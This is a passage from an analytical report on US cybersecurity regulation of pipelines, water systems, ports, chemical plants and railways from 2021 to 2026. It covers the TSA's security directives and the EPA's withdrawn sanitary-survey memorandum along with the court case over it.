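A pipeline operator that could not carry out a measure had to tell the TSA and could ask the agency to approve a substitute. Many operators proposed substitutes, and the TSA had to review each one individually, which required specialists who had long been scarce in its pipeline branch. An operator waiting for an answer could not be certain whether it was complying.

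Within a year the TSA had concluded that its detailed requirements limited operators' ability to tailor them to their own equipment and to adopt newer defences. By then it had also faced an industry backlash, according to The Record's *TSA renews cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines*.

An ordinary rulemaking would probably have exposed most of these problems. Any pipeline engineer could have read the published proposal and explained what happens when a controller has to restart, and the TSA would have had to respond. Operators can also comment on a directive, but their comments do not delay it.

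### The 2022 rewrite

In July 2022 the TSA (2022) announced a new security directive with the same aims and far less detail. It takes the performance-based approach that Senator Lieberman proposed ten years earlier and sets four results for operators to achieve.

Operators must segment their networks by putting barriers, such as firewalls, between business computers and control equipment, so that either side can keep working safely when an intruder has taken over the other. If Colonial's managers had trusted such a barrier, they might have kept fuel moving while they cleaned up the office network.

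Segmentation alone may not be enough, because a pipeline company also needs its business computers for tasks such as tracking whose fuel is where and sending bills. The TSA allowed for this by defining a "critical cyber system" to include both control equipment and business services whose loss could disrupt operations.

Next, an operator must keep unauthorized people out of critical systems. It can choose how, for example with individual passwords, a second proof of identity, or a guarded gateway that staff must log in to before reaching an old controller. An operator would find it hard to justify a remote-access account like the one DarkSide used.

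Operators must also monitor critical systems continuously, detect threats and correct anomalies. Control networks are quite well suited to monitoring because they do much the same things all day. A pump controller that starts exchanging messages with an unfamiliar computer stands out more than an office computer doing the same.

The patching requirement changed most. Operators must install software fixes "in a timely manner", using a method that ranks them by risk. They can immediately fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting and leave a well-protected pump controller until the next planned shutdown. In practice, the TSA decides what counts as timely. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it, the vague wording could also let the agency press for faster patching without rewriting the directive.

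The results the TSA requires are so general that they would be hard to enforce on their own, so each operator must also write a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan describing the measures it will use and when each will be ready. Once the TSA approves the plan, the operator must carry out all of it and get permission to change it. In effect, each company writes the detailed rules that the TSA enforces. Some companies that own both pipelines and power equipment include measures from NERC's standards in their plans.

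An operator must also have an incident response plan and a programme for testing its defences. The tests can include simulated attacks on the network by specialists, and the operator must review the network's design at least every two years.

The TSA decides which pipelines are critical, but operators identify their own critical cyber systems, and most of the protection measures apply only to those systems. GAO found much the same flaw in the earlier voluntary programme. The TSA can now refuse to approve a plan that lists suspiciously few systems, but to do so it needs staff who know enough about a company's network to see what is missing.

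### Renewals, 2022 to 2026

The TSA amended both orders in December 2021 and has renewed them repeatedly since. The 2022 rewrite was the only big change.

| In force from | Order | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Reporting (01) | Original version |
| 26 July 2021 | Protection (02) | Original version, with detailed measures |
| 29 May 2022 | Reporting (01B) | Time allowed to report an incident rises from 12 to 24 hours |
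| 27 July 2022 | Protection (02C) | Required results replace detailed measures |
| 29 May 2023 | Reporting (01C) | Nothing of substance |
| 27 July 2023 | Protection (02D) | More testing and auditing |
| 29 May 2024 | Reporting (01D) | Clearer definitions and reporting instructions |
| 27 July 2024 | Protection (02E) | Clearer division of duties between operators and third parties |
| 3 May 2025 | Protection (02F) | Replaces 02E before it expires |

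The 2023 changes to the protection order were the most demanding made since its rewrite. Operators must now send the TSA a plan each year for assessing their defences, along with the previous year's results. They must assess every measure within three years and exercise at least two parts of their incident response plan annually. Ron Fabela, of the security company XONA Systems, told The Record that the agency had closed some loopholes that appeared once operators began applying the directives.

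When the oversight board ratified the 2024 versions of the directives, it also let the TSA extend them past their expiry dates without another board review. The agency may change only the date, and it must record its reasons and notify the board. DHS published this arrangement on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, and CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* described the TSA as "locking in" the directives before the transition.

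The new Republican administration had campaigned on deregulation, but it renewed the protection order created under its Democratic predecessor. The TSA issued the replacement nearly three months before the order was due to expire and kept the familiar measures, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the industrial security company Dragos.

The agency also expected the orders to last. In a notice dated 30 December 2025, *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), the TSA asked the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting the documents that the protection order requires for three more years. The TSA estimated that 100 operators would spend 80,231 hours a year on them, or about 800 hours each, which is 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

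The figure covers only paperwork, including the TSA's older voluntary security reviews, and leaves out the cost of firewalls, monitoring and engineers' time. Nobody commented on the preliminary notice the TSA published in August 2025. Few people comment on such notices, but the pipeline associations follow the TSA closely and would probably have written in if the paperwork had been a serious grievance.

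Reporting incidents takes much less time. The TSA estimated it at 726 hours a year for 100 operators, down from 4,109 in an earlier estimate, because submitting a report to CISA had become quicker, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Security Paperwork Gets Another Routine TSA Extension*.

ModernAction's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) reported that the TSA was still renewing similar paperwork for other kinds of surface transport in September 2026. The agency was still running its emergency programme more than five years after Colonial.

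### The proposed permanent rule

When the TSA announced the rewrite in July 2022, it said it would also begin an ordinary rulemaking. It started that November with an advance notice, an optional step in which an agency asks for views before drafting a rule. The White House budget office had taken about a month to clear the notice, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog. Thirty-five commenters raised almost 600 separate issues.

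*TSA updates security directive for pipeline operators with requirements for testing plans* (Mitchell, 2023) reported in July 2023 that people expected the proposed rule that autumn. The TSA published it on 7 November 2024, two days after the presidential election.

The proposed rule would cover just under 300 transport operators:

| Type of operator | Number covered | Approximate total | Industry's cost over ten years |
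|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline systems | 115 | 2,105 | $580 million |
| Freight railways | 73 | 620 | $686 million |
| Passenger railways and transit agencies | 34 | 92 | $881 million |
| Long-distance bus companies | 71 | not given | $0.2 million |

Bus companies would only have to report incidents, which is why their cost is so small. The estimated cost for pipelines is about $5 million per system over the decade, a little more than the ransom Colonial paid. About 95 percent of pipeline systems would stay outside the rule, and the TSA would continue voluntary visits to some of them.

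Most of the proposal's pipeline requirements come from the directives. Each operator would compare its defences once a year with a target based on NIST's framework, write an operating plan for the TSA to approve, and test whether the plan works. The proposal goes further than the directives on staff training and supplier security. An operator would have to name an executive accountable for the programme, and its assessors could have no personal financial interest in the result. Every covered pipeline operator would need an incident response plan, whether or not it had identified any critical cyber systems.

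Among its reasons for acting, the TSA quoted a DHS assessment that attackers had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets including pipelines.

The TSA estimated that overseeing the rule would cost it $14.2 million over ten years, less than 1 percent of the rule's total cost. Oversight may be the weakest part of the proposal. A performance-based rule depends on officials who can read a company's plan and recognize a poor one, and the TSA would oversee nearly 300 companies. The agency's old guidelines failed partly because it lacked staff, and by its own estimate the proposal would give it little extra money for a much harder job.

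Industry groups raised their main objections in comments on the 2022 advance notice. Commenters included the American Petroleum Institute, the American Gas Association and the main railway associations. Most groups supported a rule built on the directives and praised the 2022 approach. Many commenters wanted the TSA to match its requirements to existing ones, such as NERC's standards, so that companies with several regulators would not have to repeat work. One commenter warned against detailed training requirements, for much the same reason that detailed password rules had failed.

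Commenters generally opposed having to hire outside assessors, which they saw as making companies pay for the government's inspections. They have a point about who pays, but somebody has to check the work, and the TSA had not shown that it could do so itself. The proposal does not require an outside firm, and an operator could seemingly use its own staff if they had no financial interest in the outcome.

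A few commenters opposed any regulation for the time being, arguing that voluntary measures were enough or that the TSA should wait for other standards to mature. Colonial had voluntary guidelines and an offer of a free review before the attack, which weakens their case.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 5 February 2025, about two weeks into the new administration. The TSA had still not issued a final rule by 26 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), which warned that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow it. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the TSA had issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The proposal is best described as delayed, though it could stay that way indefinitely.

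### Fast orders and a missing rule

The pipeline directives are the best evidence that an American sector regulator can move quickly. The TSA imposed binding requirements on the industry within three weeks of an attack, after relying on persuasion for almost two decades. It corrected its worst mistake within a year, whereas the grid's regulators took more than eight years to correct theirs. No rule on incident reporting or water security has moved nearly as fast.

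But the TSA had advantages that few regulators have. It already had emergency powers, it knew from its list of top pipelines which operators were important, and the public had just been through a week of petrol shortages. The EPA has no comparable power to issue general security orders, so it could not have done the same for water after an equivalent attack.

The TSA's response was also slower than the dates suggest. Operators spent much of the first year asking for exceptions to rules that did not fit their equipment, and the TSA spent it answering them. Workable requirements took about 14 months from the attack, rather than three weeks. That is still fast, but closer to the pace of an ordinary rule.

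An emergency order made sense in May 2021, when the TSA could not know whether another pipeline was about to go down. The delay that followed is harder to defend, because the agency could have started an ordinary rule that summer under authority Congress gave it in 2007. Instead, it waited until late 2022 to ask for comments and until late 2024 to propose a rule. The directives probably explain some of the delay. While they are in force, the TSA has most of what it wants and companies know what they must do, so neither has much reason to hurry.

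A permanent rule might change little in practice for the hundred or so operators on the TSA's list. It would matter more to the public, because it would be harder to undo. A later administration would normally have to go through notice and comment again to end the requirements, with reasons that could survive in court, but it can end a directive by letting it expire.

The courts have not forced the TSA to replace its emergency orders with a rule. Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board’s Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026) reported that when the TSA won the Spokane airport case in January 2026, Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the agency has the statutory authority to regulate cybersecurity. But the proposed rule had helped reassure the judges in the railway case. If the TSA abandons that rule, the next company to sue can ask why the agency still relies on emergency orders when it has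 been able to write an ordinary pipeline rule since 2007.

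## Water in 2023: a mandate withdrawn after a court stay

The EPA had no emergency power like the TSA's, so when the White House wanted binding security rules for water, the agency had to look for authority in its existing rules. It used the sanitary survey, a periodic inspection of public water systems that states usually carry out. On 3 March 2023, the day after the Biden administration published its National Cybersecurity Strategy, the EPA sent state regulators a memorandum saying that its survey rules already required them to check the security of operational technology. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum, and the EPA withdrew it seven months after issuing it, before any judge had ruled on whether the agency's reading of its rules was right.

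### How the EPA read its survey rules

Sanitary surveys long predate concerns about hacking. An inspector checks the wells, treatment plant, tanks and pumps on site for anything that could let contamination into the water, such as a cracked well casing or a missing vent screen. Almost every state runs its own drinking-water programme under EPA supervision, an arrangement called primacy. To keep primacy, a state must inspect its water systems as EPA regulations require, usually every three to five years.

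The EPA's reasoning went as follows:

1. Sections 142.16(b)(3) and 142.16(o)(2) of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations require states to carry out sanitary surveys. The first provision applies to systems that use rivers and lakes, and the second to systems that use groundwater.
2. The regulations define a survey as an on-site review of a system's water source, facilities, equipment, operation and maintenance. Its purpose is to judge whether these are adequate for producing and distributing safe water. Pumps and their controls are on the list of things to inspect.
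3. If a computer runs a pump or doses a chemical, it is part of the system's "equipment" or "operation". A state that never asks whether an intruder could take over that computer has not judged whether the equipment is adequate.
4. States must be able to make systems correct any "significant deficiency" that a survey finds. This must include serious gaps in cybersecurity.

The duty to correct deficiencies gave the memorandum its force. Under the groundwater rules, a significant deficiency is a defect or breakdown that the state judges is letting, or could let, contamination into the water. The EPA adapted this definition to computers by including any missing safeguard or known weakness with a high risk that someone would exploit it to compromise technology used to treat or distribute water. An obvious example would be a pump controller that anyone could reach over the internet with the factory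 password.

The state decided which gaps were significant, and the ordinary deadlines then applied. A groundwater system has 120 days to fix a deficiency or start following a state-approved plan. A surface water system has 45 days to explain in writing how and when it will deal with the problem.

The EPA gave states a choice of methods. Inspectors could assess the technology themselves during the survey, or review an assessment that the utility or an outside assessor had done beforehand. A state that already had a suitable security programme could use that instead. The agency also supplied a checklist, which it presented as optional, with questions on matters such as default passwords and former employees' accounts.

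The EPA's reading is plausible, since the regulations already mention controls. If an inspector found the chlorine controls in an unlocked shed by a public road, that would clearly belong in the survey report. A controller that a stranger can operate from another country poses much the same danger to the water.

The timing of the EPA's interpretation is harder to defend, because if the survey rules had always required a security check, states had been breaking them for years without the EPA objecting. Even when the agency reviewed its powers after President Obama's 2013 executive order, it did not tell states that their inspectors should check cybersecurity.

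### Why the EPA chose a memorandum

Officials doubted that a divided Congress would pass any cybersecurity bill after Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023. The national strategy therefore relied heavily on adding security to existing rules, and the EPA was the first agency to try it, according to The Record's *EPA says litigation from Republicans, water companies forced withdrawal of cybersecurity memo*. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, had called the EPA's plan a "creative approach" the previous autumn. The phrase was unhelpful to the EPA, which would soon argue that it was only explaining what the law already required.

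The memorandum applied immediately, whereas an ordinary rule would have taken two or three years to write. States would then normally have had another two years to adopt it, so inspectors might not have started asking about passwords until 2027 or later.

The EPA invited comments after issuing the memorandum, and AMWA and other water associations had already told the agency they opposed the plan. But the EPA had no legal duty to respond, and it produced no full estimate of the memorandum's cost.

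A memorandum is as easy to withdraw as to issue, so even if the EPA had won in court, the next administration could have ended the requirement with a letter.

### The case against the memorandum

On 17 April 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, all under Republican control, asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in St Louis, to strike down the memorandum. They filed at the end of the 45 days the Safe Drinking Water Act allows for such a challenge. In May, the American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents utilities and water professionals, and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which represents small systems, asked to join the case. Mitchell's *Court approves water industry groups’ petition to intervene in lawsuit* (2023) reported on 31 May that the court had allowed both to join.

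The challengers filed their main briefs in July. The EPA withdrew the memorandum almost seven weeks before its own brief was due, so its defence is found mainly in the memorandum and in officials' public statements.

The states argued that the EPA had made a new rule without notice and comment and labelled it an interpretation. Their petition pointed to the agency's "six-page checklist and sixteen new 'significant deficiencies'", according to Mitchell's *Three states sue to block EPA from applying new cyber requirements* (2023). It also noted that the EPA's 2019 guidance on surveys did not contain the words "cybersecurity" or "internet". In their later brief, the states added that the EPA had changed its policy without admitting it. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, which the EPA could hardly do while maintaining that the rules had always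 meant this.

The states had a useful precedent from the same court, the Eighth Circuit. In *Iowa League of Cities v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a group of Iowa cities challenged two letters about sewage treatment that the EPA had sent to Senator Chuck Grassley. Among other things, the cities wanted to know whether a plant could use a chemical process to handle extra water during storms. The EPA told Grassley that a plant could do so only if it had no feasible alternative, and later described the letters as merely discussing existing requirements. The judges gave little weight to that description, asked whether the letters were binding in practice, and concluded that the EPA had made new rules without notice and comment.

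Under that test, it matters that the 2023 memorandum required states to change their inspections and utilities to fix what the inspectors found, and that the EPA could act against states that refused. On the other hand, the sewage letters departed from regulations that left cities free to choose their technology, while the memorandum applied a regulation's general words to equipment that had become common since the EPA wrote them, which is a normal use of an interpretive rule.

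The EPA would probably also have asked the judges to defer to its reading of its own regulation. The Supreme Court narrowed that deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Judges may defer only if the regulation is still ambiguous after they have done their best to interpret it, and they should be wary of a reading that takes people by surprise. The states could easily have shown that the EPA's reading surprised them.

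**Conflict with the 2018 law.** The challengers' objection to the EPA's authority went deeper, because a better procedure could not have cured it. Congress had dealt with the security of water systems' computers in 2018, and its scheme was much lighter than the EPA's:

| | 2018 law | 2023 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | Any public water system that uses operational technology |
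| Who judges the security | The utility | The state, directly or by reviewing an assessment |
| How often | Every five years | At each survey, usually every three to five years |
| What regulators receive | A certificate | Findings about the system's weaknesses |
| Duty to fix serious gaps | None | Yes |

The water associations argued that Congress wanted the EPA to help small systems with cybersecurity, not regulate them, according to a law firm's summary that Kozol co-wrote. The 2018 law covers about 9,600 of the country's roughly 150,000 public water systems, some of which serve as few as 25 people. Many of the smallest have no operational technology, but the EPA's memorandum would still have extended a security duty to thousands of systems that Congress had left out.

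The EPA's best reply would have been that the 2018 law and the survey rules serve different purposes. The law requires utilities to plan for attacks and disasters, whereas inspectors check whether equipment is fit to deliver safe water today. Congress did not repeal or limit the survey rules in 2018, and a utility's duty to assess its own pumps has never stopped an inspector from looking at them. This argument is good for large systems but weaker for small ones, because Congress appears to have chosen the 3,300-person threshold deliberately.

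Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that systems with as few as 25 customers would have to pay for upgrades, The Record reported in *EPA says court decision to ban new rule ‘undercuts’ cybersecurity efforts*. She added that the Safe Drinking Water Act exempted systems serving fewer than 3,300 people. That exemption applies to the act's 2018 assessment duty but not to its other requirements, such as sanitary surveys.

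The EPA answered that utilities could adopt most cybersecurity practices at minimal cost, and that federal loan funds and grants could help with the rest. It was probably right about changing passwords, removing old accounts and cutting unnecessary internet connections. But a town whose controller cannot accept a password may have to replace the controller or pay a contractor to restrict access to it. Neither side had good cost figures, partly because the EPA had skipped the rulemaking procedure that usually produces them.

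State inspectors are mostly engineers and public-health staff without cyber training. Greg Kail, AWWA's communications director, told The Record that state agencies lacked the staff, training and expertise to evaluate security programmes, and that utilities might spend money on an inspector's mistaken priorities. The states also pointed out that an inspection every three to five years would not keep up with new threats.

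The challengers had a point about training, but they overstated it. An inspector doesn't need to be a security specialist to ask whether a controller still has its factory password, and the EPA was offering training and help with assessments. Not all states felt unprepared. When the memorandum came out, officials in Minnesota, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Hampshire and Wisconsin said they were already working with the EPA on it. The three- to five-year interval between inspections is also a poor reason for never checking.

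Under the memorandum, a state without trained inspectors could let utilities assess themselves, but its inspectors would then have been reading assessments they were not equipped to question, much as the EPA does with the certificates it receives under the 2018 law.

Kail also warned that federal and state law did not protect information from sanitary surveys. If a state disclosed a town's security weakness, attackers would have a target. This objection was strong, and the problem arose partly from the EPA's choice of procedure. Under the groundwater rules, a community system must tell its customers about any significant deficiency it has not corrected, and repeat the notice each year until it has. That is sensible for a cracked well, but telling the public about an exposed controller is dangerous. The EPA could have written an exception for security findings in an ordinary rulemaking. An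 interpretive rule cannot amend a regulation, so the memorandum left the notice requirement in place and made states responsible for keeping sensitive details out of public records.

The states also objected on grounds of sovereignty, because the EPA could withdraw millions of dollars in funding and take over enforcement if a state failed to carry out the new inspections. The EPA could answer that states accept its inspection rules in return for primacy. That answer is sound only if those rules already included the security check when the states accepted them, which depends on whether the memorandum interpreted existing rules or added to them.

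The water associations were open to some regulation. Kail said there was broad agreement that the sector needed oversight, and that AWWA wanted a system like the electricity industry's, in which the sector would draft minimum requirements and the EPA would oversee them. But Congress had created the grid's system by statute and had not done the same for water, so when the associations stopped the memorandum, the sector had neither system.

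### The stay and the withdrawal

On 12 July 2023, the Eighth Circuit granted a motion by AWWA and NRWA to suspend the memorandum while the case continued. The ruling, in *State of Missouri v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), is one sentence long and gives no reasons, and the order does not name the judges.

The court only paused the rule, although some press reports, including The Record's, said it had struck the rule down. The judges did not decide whether the memorandum was really an interpretive rule, whether the Safe Drinking Water Act allows the EPA to require security inspections, or whether the 2018 law rules them out.

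Courts considering a stay usually ask whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a pause would affect others and the public. The judges who granted this stay probably thought the challengers had a reasonable case, but they may have been persuaded mainly by the compliance costs that utilities would never recover. The court gave no written reasons, so nobody outside it can tell which factor mattered most.

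The stay's reach was in some doubt. AWWA (2023) announced that it applied to all AWWA and NRWA members nationwide, which suggests that other utilities might still have been subject to the memorandum. But the order contains no such limit and suspends the memorandum itself.

The EPA called the decision disappointing. In August it obtained a 60-day extension to "evaluate options", which moved the deadline for its brief from 27 September to 27 November. ASDWA, the association of the state officials who would have had to carry out a national cybersecurity regulation, speculated in *EPA Granted Extension in Cybersecurity Policy Litigation* (2023) that the agency might be moving towards one.

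Instead, on 11 October, Radhika Fox, the EPA's assistant administrator for water, withdrew the mandate in a one-page memorandum to state regulators, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. Fox attributed the decision to the litigation and did not concede that the interpretation had been wrong. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, thought the EPA had probably expected to lose and did not want to waste public money. He called the lawsuit short-sighted because, he said, the EPA had required only an assessment of threats. In fact, the states would also have had to make utilities fix serious gaps.

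By withdrawing the mandate before the Eighth Circuit ruled on it, the EPA avoided a decision that could have held that the Safe Drinking Water Act gives it no power over cybersecurity inspections. Such a ruling would have hampered any later rule, but avoiding it was probably worth little, because the agency had no new rule in preparation.

### What the EPA fell back on

After the EPA withdrew the mandate, Fox encouraged all states to review utilities' security voluntarily, during sanitary surveys or in some other way. EPA's *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* offers risk assessments, expert advice and training. CISA had begun offering water systems free weekly scans for known weaknesses in equipment visible from the internet. These programmes can help utilities that want help, but the states most likely to carry out voluntary reviews were those already doing them, and the three that had sued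 had little reason to start.

In late November 2023, about six weeks after the EPA withdrew its memorandum, hackers linked to Iran took over an Israeli-made Unitronics controller at a pumping station belonging to the water authority in Aliquippa, a small town near Pittsburgh. They also hit similar devices around the country, many of which still had their default password. Staff in Aliquippa switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. The EPA's checklist included default passwords, so an inspector following the memorandum would have known to ask about them, though the state might not have reached Aliquippa in time even if the memorandum had stayed in force.

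On 19 March 2024 the EPA's administrator, Michael Regan, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wrote to every state governor. They warned about the Iranian attacks and about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into the networks of American infrastructure, including water systems. They asked states to make sure utilities assessed their defences, and invited state environment, health and homeland security officials to a meeting two days later. The National Security Council then asked each state for a plan to deal with the most serious weaknesses in its water systems, with a final version due by late June.

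The EPA could neither compel a governor to send a plan nor enforce one it received. The request still had some value because a state often has more authority over its utilities than the EPA does. A few states already had their own security rules for water systems, so a willing governor could do things the EPA could not. But this approach protects utilities most in states that already take the problem seriously.

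The EPA's only compulsory tool was the 2018 law, which it began to enforce more vigorously. In an enforcement alert on 20 May 2024, it announced more inspections, after finding that most of the utilities it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking the law. It had taken more than 100 enforcement actions under the same section of the law since 2020, and warned that it might use its emergency powers where a system faced imminent danger.

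An EPA inspector can demand to see a utility's risk assessment and emergency plan, and the agency can penalize a utility that has neither or whose documents omit subjects the law lists. This is an improvement on accepting a certificate. But the EPA cannot use the 2018 law to make a utility fix weaknesses the utility has recorded, and the law does not cover the smallest systems.

In 2024 GAO found that the EPA had not taken key steps to manage cyber risk to the water sector. Among other things, GAO recommended that the agency evaluate its legal authority over cybersecurity and ask for more if needed.

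### Would an ordinary rule have survived?

No court has decided whether the EPA could have imposed the same requirement through notice and comment, so the answer has to be inferred from the statute and related cases.

The procedural objection would have disappeared, and the practical ones would have been easier to address. The EPA could have published cost estimates, given small towns more time or exempted them, and changed the notice requirement so that utilities did not have to publicly disclose their weaknesses.

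The remaining question would have been whether the Safe Drinking Water Act allows such a rule. Two passages in the act were useful to the EPA. One lets a state keep primacy only if it makes "such inspections as the Administrator may require by regulation". The other says drinking-water regulations include procedures to ensure the "proper operation and maintenance" of a system, and a computer that controls how much chlorine goes into the water is plainly part of the system's operation.

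The main obstacle is the 2018 law, which specifically addressed water systems' computers. Courts often hold that when Congress has addressed a subject specifically, an agency cannot use a general power to impose something stricter. The 2021 infrastructure law told the EPA to plan technical support that water systems were free to refuse, but it also left the EPA's existing powers unchanged, so each side could have cited it.

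The 2013 sewage case would not have helped the EPA either. The Eighth Circuit found a procedural fault, and it also held that the EPA had exceeded its authority under the Clean Water Act, which lets the agency limit what a sewage plant discharges but not dictate the treatment process inside. That holding does not transfer directly to the Safe Drinking Water Act, which has broader language about operation. Still, it shows that the court was willing to enforce the limits of a water law against the EPA even when the procedural fault was enough to decide the case.

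If the EPA had begun a rule in 2023, the rule would also have reached the courts after *Loper Bright*. The timing would have hurt the EPA less than it might seem, because the passage on inspections comes close to leaving the choice to the agency. The dispute would have been about how far that choice extends given the 2018 law.

A rule that copied the memorandum and covered every small system would probably have failed in the Eighth Circuit. The EPA would have had a better chance, perhaps about even, with a rule that covered only systems serving more than 3,300 people and had inspectors check only whether an outsider could operate the treatment or pumping controls. It could have defended that rule as an ordinary equipment check and left wider security planning to the 2018 law.

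Even a lawful rule would have needed an administration willing to finish it. If the EPA had started one in October 2023, it would probably have had a proposal but no final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. The TSA's pipeline rule was also only a proposal then and has stalled since, although it had far more industry support than the EPA's plan.

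## Ports, chemicals, railways, telecoms and hospitals, 2021 to 2026

The EPA's water mandate relied on a statute that barely mentions computers, and it bypassed notice and comment. One case cannot show which weakness mattered more, but other sectors help to separate the two. Between 2021 and 2026, federal agencies tried to impose or tighten security rules for ports, railways, telephone companies and hospitals, using a different kind of legal authority in each sector. In the same period, Congress let established rules for chemical plants expire.

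### Ports

Since 2002 the Maritime Transportation Security Act has required port facilities, offshore platforms and many American ships to have security plans approved by the Coast Guard. In October 2018 Congress amended the act so that each plan must cover detecting, responding to and recovering from cyber risks that could cause a serious security incident. The Coast Guard can reject a port operator's plan, whereas the water law Congress passed the same month only requires a utility to certify that it has assessed its own computers.

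In March 2020 the Coast Guard told port facilities that its existing regulations required them to address cybersecurity. The EPA took a similar approach with water systems three years later and had to withdraw it. The Coast Guard was in a stronger legal position because its regulations already listed computer systems and networks among the things a security assessment must cover, and it left the choice of measures to the operators.

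The Coast Guard then wrote binding minimum standards through the ordinary rulemaking process. It published a proposal in February 2024, allowed 90 days for comments, received 99 submissions and issued the final rule on 17 January 2025. Less than eleven months from proposal to final rule is quick for a cyber rule, but this one came more than six years after Congress changed the act.

The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) requires each operator to appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess its systems and submit a cybersecurity plan. Operators must change default passwords before putting equipment into use, require multifactor authentication for remote access to control equipment, and remove the accounts of staff who leave. If attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw in a critical system, operators must fix it or otherwise protect against it "without delay".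 They must hold two drills a year and commission a penetration test whenever they renew the plan.

Some of these measures are as specific as the ones that caused the TSA so much trouble in 2021, but shipping companies and engineers could read them first, and the Coast Guard changed several before they became binding. It had proposed a drill every three months and an assessment within 12 months, but the final rule requires two drills a year and allows 24 months for the assessment. The Coast Guard also required automatic lockouts after failed logins only on office computers, so the rule will not lock a worker out of a pump or crane in the middle of a job. An operator that cannot change a default password may use another safeguard, and one that thinks a requirement is unnecessary for its site can apply for a waiver after completing its assessment.

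The Coast Guard used a quick order for only one urgent problem. In the same week as the proposal, it issued a separate directive to ports with ship-to-shore cranes made in China. It put its general standards through notice and comment, whereas the TSA has used emergency orders for its general pipeline standards since 2021.

The Coast Guard estimated that the rule would cost industry and government about $1.2 billion, or $138.7 million a year, which implies a period of about ten years. Shipping companies raised the most consequential objection, that the rule would be hard to carry out on board. The Coast Guard responded by asking for comments on giving American ships another two to five years to comply, but it had not published a decision by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

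The rule took effect on 16 July 2025. Operators have had to report incidents since then, and had until January 2026 to train everyone who uses their computers or control systems. Their assessments and plans are not due until July 2027, so the Coast Guard still has to do most of the work of judging those plans.

The Coast Guard issued the rule three days before President Trump took office, so the new Congress could have cancelled it by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. Republicans used the act against a string of Biden-era rules in 2025 but left this one alone. It probably survived partly because it had explicit statutory backing and because both parties were concerned about Chinese equipment in ports.

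### Chemical plants

Chemical plants had an operating security mandate that Congress had ordered and much of the industry supported, but it ended.

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write security rules for high-risk chemical plants. The department's 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required any site holding more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals to report it. Officials then identified the high-risk sites, which numbered about 3,300 by 2023, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including one on cybersecurity, and government inspectors checked that the site followed it. Companies also submitted the names of staff and contractors for checks against the government's terrorist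 watch list. When Senator Grassley cited the programme as a failure in 2012, the department had barely begun approving plans, but it later cleared the backlog.

Congress never made the programme permanent. According to Bulk Transporter, Congress extended the law four times with support from both parties, most recently in July 2020, which kept it in force until 27 July 2023. On 25 July the House voted to extend it for another two years. The next afternoon Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take up the House bill at once, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2023). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

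The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which takes a few minutes if nobody objects. A single objection sends the bill back to the slow ordinary procedure. The majority leader files a motion to end debate, waits for the vote, needs 60 votes to win it and then has to allow up to 30 more hours of debate. He may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to pass it, which can take a week. Paul objected on a Wednesday and the programme expired the next day. Senators spent that day finishing the annual defence bill and then left until 5 September, as MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023) reported.

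In return for his consent, Paul wanted an amendment requiring every new proposal before Congress to be scored on how far it duplicated existing programmes, according to ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023). Such a score might be useful, but it would have changed how Congress handles all bills, and the chemical rules were a poor example of duplication. Representative Michael Guest, a Mississippi Republican, described the programme in the Congressional Record (2023) as the only federal one focused on security at chemical sites. Environmental and workplace inspectors also visit these sites, but their main concern is accidents.

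Paul's objection explains why the law lapsed in July but not why it stayed lapsed. The Senate could have taken up the bill under its ordinary procedure in September. After a 409 to 1 vote in the House, it would very probably have passed. Senate leaders never gave it floor time, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The regulations remain in print, but CISA, which ran the programme, has no power to enforce them. It can no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or hold them to the security plans they wrote, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Four months after the lapse, Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security. CISA still offers voluntary help.

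Many of the regulated companies wanted the programme back. The National Association of Chemical Distributors had pressed Congress to renew it, and complained afterwards that plants had to face national security threats "on their own". Its members had already paid for most of the fences, cameras and network controls. They also lost the screening of new employees against the terrorist watch list, which only the government can do.

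### Railways

The TSA extended its pipeline approach to railways in December 2021. Its *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements* (2021) set out orders for higher-risk freight railways, passenger railways and urban transit systems. These operators had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA within 24 hours, write a response plan and assess their weaknesses. In October 2022 the agency added a performance-based order on protection, much like the rewritten one for pipelines. It covers freight companies with annual revenues of at least $900 million, carriers of explosives, poisonous gases and similar cargo, and lines the military would need in a war.

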